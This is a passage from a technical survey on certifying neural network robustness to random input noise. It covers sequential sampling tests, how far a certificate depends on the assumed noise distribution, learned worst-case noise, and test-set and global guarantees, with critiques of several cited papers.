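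These averages depend on the mix of images, because any sequential method needs few samples when the network is far from the threshold on most of them. The comparison with 100,000 samples also slightly favors sequential testing, because a fixed sample lets the certifier report the largest radius the sample supports, whereas the sequential test only gives a yes or no for one radius.

Sequential sampling can use a graphics processor inefficiently, because the processor is fastest when it runs many inputs together. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation of PRoA. Voráček's experiments avoid it by filling each batch of 100 with noisy versions of several images that are still undecided.

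Betting also works for the mean of any quantity with a known range, as *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, shows. Li, Li and Dai (2023), in *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion*, describe the paper's main method as the growth of a gambler's capital. Voráček's version is more specialised to failure counts, just as the exact binomial limit is more specialised than Bernstein's inequality.

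### Sequential tests beyond noisy images

Some networks give random outputs even for a fixed input, which adds a second layer of sampling. *ProTIP* (2024) certifies text-to-image models against random changes to a prompt. It generates several images for each altered prompt and runs a statistical test on them to decide whether that prompt counts as a failure. It checks the results at five stages and stops early if the outcome is already clear. An outer loop uses an adaptive concentration inequality, as PRoA does, to decide how many altered prompts to try.

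For one prompt, the inner test cleared 246 harmless changes at the first stage and identified 68% of the harmful ones before the last stage. In another example, a fixed-size Hoeffding test with 50 altered prompts wrongly found that the model failed the requirement, while ProTIP needed 78 to correctly verify that it passed. A single example is little evidence of how often either method errs. The inner test can also misjudge a prompt, and the certificate's reliability depends on the accuracy of the labels that the outer loop counts.

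*ProCerDCL* (2026) applies sequential testing to networks that a compiler has optimised to run faster. Like PROVERO, it tests a threshold θ with a gap η, but it uses a single set of samples for both answers. At each checkpoint, it compares an upper limit on the failure probability with one end of the gap and a lower limit with the other. The limits hold at all checkpoints together, so stopping early does not raise the chance of error. If neither answer is justified when it reaches its cap, it returns "none". It keeps PROVERO's easily stated guarantee without discarding the samples from inconclusive tests.

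## How much does a certificate depend on the assumed noise?

A certificate covers only the noise distribution that the certifier sampled from. In the running example, the network fails with probability 3.125% when each coordinate of the noise is uniform on [−1, 1]. If each coordinate is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other, the range and mean stay the same, but the noise always lands on one of the four corners of the square. The network fails at one of these corners, (1, 1), so its failure probability is 25%, five times the 5% tolerance that it meets under uniform noise.

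### Weaker assumptions, larger failure probabilities

When we assume less about the noise inside the box, we have to allow for a higher failure probability. In the running example, we can compute the largest possible failure probability exactly under each assumption.

| Assumption about the noise in the box | Largest failure probability | Noise that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates independent and uniform | 3.125% | the uniform noise itself |
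| Coordinates independent, each symmetric about 0 | 25% | each coordinate is ±1 with equal probability |
| Coordinates independent, each with mean 0 | 33.3% | x₁ is ±1 with equal probability; x₂ is 0.5 with probability 2/3 and −1 otherwise |
| Each coordinate has mean 0, any dependence | 57.1% | both are 0.75 with probability 4/7 and both are −1 otherwise |
| None | 100% | always (1, 1) |

PROVEN's Hoeffding bound guarantees a success probability of at least 22.1%, so the network could fail up to 77.9% of the time. The bound holds for all the noise in the first three rows, and the noise in the third row makes the network fail 33.3% of the time. Covering the whole family therefore raises the failure rate that the bound must allow from 3.1% to 33.3%. The rest of the increase, to 77.9%, comes from looseness in the linear bounds and in Hoeffding's inequality.

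A sampling certificate is much tighter, but it covers only one noise distribution. It can still be useful if the real noise differs slightly from the assumed noise. If the real density is at most c times the assumed density everywhere, no region is more than c times as likely as before, so the failure probability is at most c times as large. In the running example, if the density is at most 1.5 times the uniform density everywhere in the square, the failure probability is at most 4.7%. No finite c covers the coin flips, because they put a quarter of their probability on a single point, which has probability zero under uniform noise.

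This correction greatly increases the number of samples needed in high dimensions. If the real density of each of 784 independent pixels may exceed the assumed one by 1%, c can be as large as 1.01⁷⁸⁴, or about 2,400. To certify a failure probability of at most 1% under the real noise, the certifier would need to certify a bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ under the assumed noise, which takes over two million samples without a failure.

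Testing several plausible distributions takes less computation. For ten noise models, a tolerance of 1% and a total error chance of 10⁻⁴, the zero-failure rule needs 1,146 samples per model, compared with 917 for a single model. If the network passes all ten tests, the certificate also holds for any random mixture of the ten, because the failure probability of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts. It does not cover noise models outside these mixtures.

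### Searching for the worst noise

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that earlier work assumes a fixed, known distribution, an assumption users can rarely justify. They instead allow a set of distributions, all confined to the box, and define non-parametric probabilistic robustness as the lowest probability of a correct answer over that set. Each row of the table above describes such a set. If the set contains every distribution in the box, the definition reduces to worst-case robustness, because some of those distributions put all their probability on one misclassified point.

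To estimate this minimum, they train a noise generator against a frozen classifier. The generator is a mixture of several Gaussian distributions on a coarse grid. Interpolation enlarges each sample to image size, and a squashing function keeps it within the radius. Gradient descent adjusts the mixture over 50 passes through the training data to make the margins as small as possible. They then draw fresh noise from the trained generator and measure how often the classifier is still right on test images it classifies correctly without noise.

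The next table gives the results for a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, where the generator mixes seven Gaussians. The noise either is independent of the image or depends on its label, its content, or both.

| Perturbation | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |
| Learned noise, same for all images | 97.51% | 91.10% | 73.25% |
| Learned noise, depends on label | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
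| Learned noise, depends on image | 98.67% | 95.01% | 84.17% |
| Learned noise, depends on both | 96.77% | 90.98% | 76.27% |
| PGD attack | 34.91% | 6.33% | 0.05% |

At the largest radius, a user who assumed uniform noise would expect errors on 2.7% of noisy images, but the learned noise causes errors on up to 35%. The gap is wider on harder tasks. For ResNet18 on TinyImageNet, accuracy was 95.17% under uniform noise and 53.20% under learned noise. This is probably partly because interpolation makes neighbouring pixels change together, so their perturbations do not cancel out.

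Wang and colleagues describe their figures as conservative, and the figures are lower than those for the usual distributions. They are still estimates, though, and they can overstate the network's worst-case robustness, which a certificate must not do. Any noise that the search finds shows that the network can do at least that badly, but the search may miss other admissible noise that is worse.

The paper's search for the worst image-dependent noise can miss the true minimum. Noise that may depend on the image includes noise that ignores it, so the true minimum at radius 16/255 can't be higher than the 73.25% reported for noise that ignores the image. The search returned 84.17%. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that stronger dependence consistently gives lower estimates. Its convergence theorem guarantees only that gradient descent approaches a point where the slope is nearly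 zero, which need not be the minimum. For the same classifier, the estimate is also 76.27% when the generator uses image features from ResNet18 but 86.41% when it uses features from the larger ResNet50.

### What a noise certificate says about an attacker

Suppose a classifier with a linear margin takes an input with 784 coordinates, and let m be the input's distance from the decision boundary. If independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = m/4 is added to every coordinate, the noise vector has a typical length of σ√784 = 7m. But only the component perpendicular to the boundary can change the prediction, and its standard deviation is m/4, so the prediction changes with a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻⁵. An attacker who knows the perpendicular direction can reach the boundary by moving the input a distance of m.

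An attacker who can only try random noise is much weaker, and needs about 22,000 tries for an even chance of success against this classifier. A noise certificate limits this kind of attack, since the chance that at least one of q tries succeeds is at most qε.

If the margin is linear, we can also calculate the distance m from the failure probability. We can't do this for a neural network, because the failing region can have any shape. In the running example, a failing disc of radius 0.01 right next to the original input would raise the failure probability by only 0.008 percentage points.

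In high dimensions, even failures too rare for any sampling test to find can be close to a typical noisy image. If a network fails with probability p under independent Gaussian noise, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all noisy inputs lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − p) of a failing one. For p = 10⁻¹⁰ this distance is about 6.4σ, while the noise itself has length about 28σ in 784 dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains the equivalent result for spheres, where, of all sets of a given size, round caps grow most slowly when expanded. It adds that this geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

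Experiments show the same contrast between random and chosen perturbations. *Adversarial robustness* (Sutton, 2024), a set of talk slides, reports tests of convolutional networks on pairs of classes. On CIFAR-10, adversarial attacks succeeded on about 90% of test images. With up to 2,000 random tries per image, random perturbations succeeded on 0.17% of images when they were apparently twice as large as the adversarial ones, and on 2.57% when they were five times as large. An image that survives 2,000 independent tries meets a tolerance of 0.46% at δ = 10⁻⁴. Nearly all of these images would therefore receive a noise certificate, even though attacks fool the network on most of them.

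### Does a higher input dimension help?

Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, proves a bound on the failure probability for perturbations of fixed length r in a random direction. For a ReLU network with d inputs, n neurons and a yes-or-no output, the prediction stays the same with probability at least

1 − n · exp(−a²d / (2r²)),

where a is the distance from the input to the nearest kink or decision boundary. The proof starts from the region around the input on which the output is constant. This region is convex and has at most n flat faces. To change the prediction, the noise has to cross at least one of them. The chance of crossing a face at distance a or more is at most exp(−a²d / (2r²)), because in high dimensions almost all directions are nearly parallel to any given face. The union bound over the faces gives the factor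 n.

For the linear classifier above, with n = 1 and r = 7m, the bound on the failure probability is e⁻⁸, or 0.034%, about ten times the true value. Kůrková concludes that robustness to noise increases rapidly with the input dimension and falls only mildly with the number of neurons.

The formula improves with d only if the total length of the noise, r, stays the same. A camera with more pixels usually has about the same noise σ per pixel, so r grows as σ√d. The exponent then becomes −a²/(2σ²), which does not depend on d. The number of neurons n also matters more than the formula suggests, because every extra neuron adds a kink that may pass close to the input and reduce a. With 2,000 neurons and 784 inputs, certifying that the prediction changes with probability at most 0.01% requires the nearest kink to be at least 0.21r away. Most kinks do not change the prediction, so the bound can be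 useless for inputs that are safe.

The theorem supports half of a 2014 conjecture by Szegedy and colleagues, who suggested that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable yet dense, as the rational numbers are among the reals. Kůrková shows that they are improbable if the network's size grows at most polynomially with d, but that they can't be dense, because an input farther than r from every kink has no failing input within r. Most images could still have a failing image imperceptibly close to them, and Sutton's figures support this.

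*Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network's adversarial robustness, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its answer, can be as little as 1/√d of an optimal classifier's, where d is the number of inputs. For 784 inputs, that is 1/28. This is compatible with Kůrková's theorem because a network can become safer against perturbations in random directions while becoming more vulnerable to those in the worst direction.

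### Sensors and adversaries

For a camera or another sensor, random noise is a better model than worst-case noise, because nothing in the sensor searches for the network's weaknesses. A worst-case test would also reject nearly every ordinary network. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues at radius 16/255, AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, reduced all twelve networks to an accuracy of 0.02% or less, although they remained 83% to 97% accurate under uniform noise. A user therefore can't use a worst-case test to determine which of them would be most accurate with a noisy camera.

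Real noise rarely follows a textbook distribution. Wang and colleagues mention that noise may increase in the dark parts of an image and that motion blur depends on how fast an object moves. Sampling methods can use recordings instead of a formula for the noise. A user could photograph the same scene 917 times and run the network on every frame. If all frames pass, the scene meets a 1% tolerance at δ = 10⁻⁴. This assumes that the frames are independent, which slow changes such as a warming sensor would violate. The result also does not cover lighting conditions missing from the recordings.

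The tolerated failure probability should reflect how often the sensor runs. At 30 frames per second, a probability of 0.01% per frame means an error every five and a half minutes on average.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure the effect of noise on a whole data set. They add Gaussian noise to the numeric features, scaled to each feature's natural spread, and compute the network's mean squared error over the data set. Their robustness measure θ is the smallest value that this error stays below with probability 1 − α, where α = 5% in their experiments. The method treats the network as a black box and also applies to networks that predict a number instead of a class. Levene and Harris repeat the calculation at noise levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and fit an S-shaped growth curve to the results, which shows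 how much noise a network tolerates before its error rises quickly.

Here α is a tolerance. Levene and Harris approximate θ by simulation, which may give a value that is too low. The largest error from 59 independent simulations would give an upper limit with 95% confidence. Averaging over the data set can also hide individual failures. For 1,000 handwritten digits, they use the Brier score, which measures the error of predicted probabilities and was 0.0137 without noise. An image that the network always gets completely wrong under noise adds at most 0.001 to this score. The choice of noise is also questionable in one of their small examples, where the only input is the calendar year.

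Only a worst-case certificate can show that a network is secure against an adversary. Baluta and colleagues found that resistance to noise correlates with resistance to attacks. This correlation can help to rank networks, but it doesn't show that any of them is secure.

### From one input to a test set

Papers usually report the share of test images that a method certifies. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test points that are both correctly classified and certified. The definition has to include correctness because noise may never change a wrong prediction. For example, a network that gives every image the same label has a failure probability of zero everywhere.

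The reported share may be wrong partly because some certificates are false. With 1,000 images and δ = 10⁻⁴ for each, the union bound guarantees that all the certificates are correct with probability at least 90%. For 10,000 images this bound is uninformative, but the expected number of false certificates is still at most one, so they change the certified accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points on average.

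Second, the test images are themselves a sample. If a method certifies about half of 500 images, the share for all images of that kind is uncertain by about ±4 points at 95% confidence. This uncertainty usually matters far more than δ. PRoA's certificates at δ = 10⁻³⁰ covered 77.5% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and that figure is uncertain by about ±2.6 points however small δ is. Spending time on testing more images instead of on a smaller δ would have reduced the total error more.

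### Guarantees for inputs that nobody has tested

A certificate for one image does not apply to other images. *Get Global Guarantees*, by Mu and Lim, therefore makes the input random too. It defines tower robustness as the probability that the network is right on an image drawn from the data distribution and then randomly perturbed. The workshop paper *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* also gives guarantees for a random input and a random perturbation together.

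Mu and Lim first run an exact binomial test on every image to decide whether its failure probability is at most κ, with an error chance of at most α. If a share P of the images passes, their lower bound on tower robustness is

(1 − κ)(P − α) / (1 + α).

With the default setting of 10% for both κ and α, the bound is at most 73.6%, even if every image passes. Much of the loss comes from a sign error in the derivation, and correcting the denominator to 1 − α raises the maximum to 90%. Smaller values of κ and α also raise it, which must be how a network trained for probabilistic robustness with Robey and colleagues' method reached a bound above 90.6% on CIFAR-10. A network with standard adversarial training reached slightly above 80%. These figures leave out the uncertainty from using a finite test set.

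A simpler way to certify the same quantity is to perturb each of 10,000 test images once and count the errors. Each image is then one independent draw, so the exact binomial limit applies directly. If 500 of the answers are wrong, the average error rate is below about 5.9% with 99.99% confidence (δ = 10⁻⁴).

Mu and Lim's framework makes worst-case and probabilistic results comparable. An image with a worst-case proof counts as fully robust, an image with only a noise certificate counts as 1 − κ, and the sum is a valid lower bound. But an average doesn't show how failures are distributed across images. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every image fails 1% of the time or that 1% of the images always fail. By Markov's inequality, an average of 0.1% guarantees only that at most 10% of images fail more than 1% of the time.

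In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) plot a cumulative robustness curve, which shows the share of inputs whose failure probability is at most t, for every t. To get enough inputs, they draw them from a generative model that has learned what images of each class look like. Estimating thousands of tiny failure probabilities by splitting would take too long, so they assume that the margins around each input are roughly normally distributed and use splitting to calibrate the result. Their guarantee on the share of robust inputs therefore depends on the accuracy of these estimates, which come with no stated probability of error.

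In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) treat the input as random and the perturbation as adversarial. They draw a sample of inputs and check each one with a local robustness oracle, such as a worst-case verifier. By the zero-failure rule, if a verifier proves worst-case robustness for 917 randomly drawn inputs, then with 99.99% confidence fewer than 1% of new inputs from the same distribution lack this robustness.

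The sample is an ε-net, a set of points that hits every region in a given family that has probability at least ε. One sample can therefore support many claims, including claims the user picks after seeing the results. Its size does not depend on the input dimension, the number of classes or how the network was trained. But the user still has to run the oracle on every sampled input, and if the oracle is an attack that may miss failures, the guarantee covers only the failures that this attack can find.

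All these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. If a user tests a network on daytime photographs and then deploys it at night, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the sensor noise is exactly as the certifier assumed.
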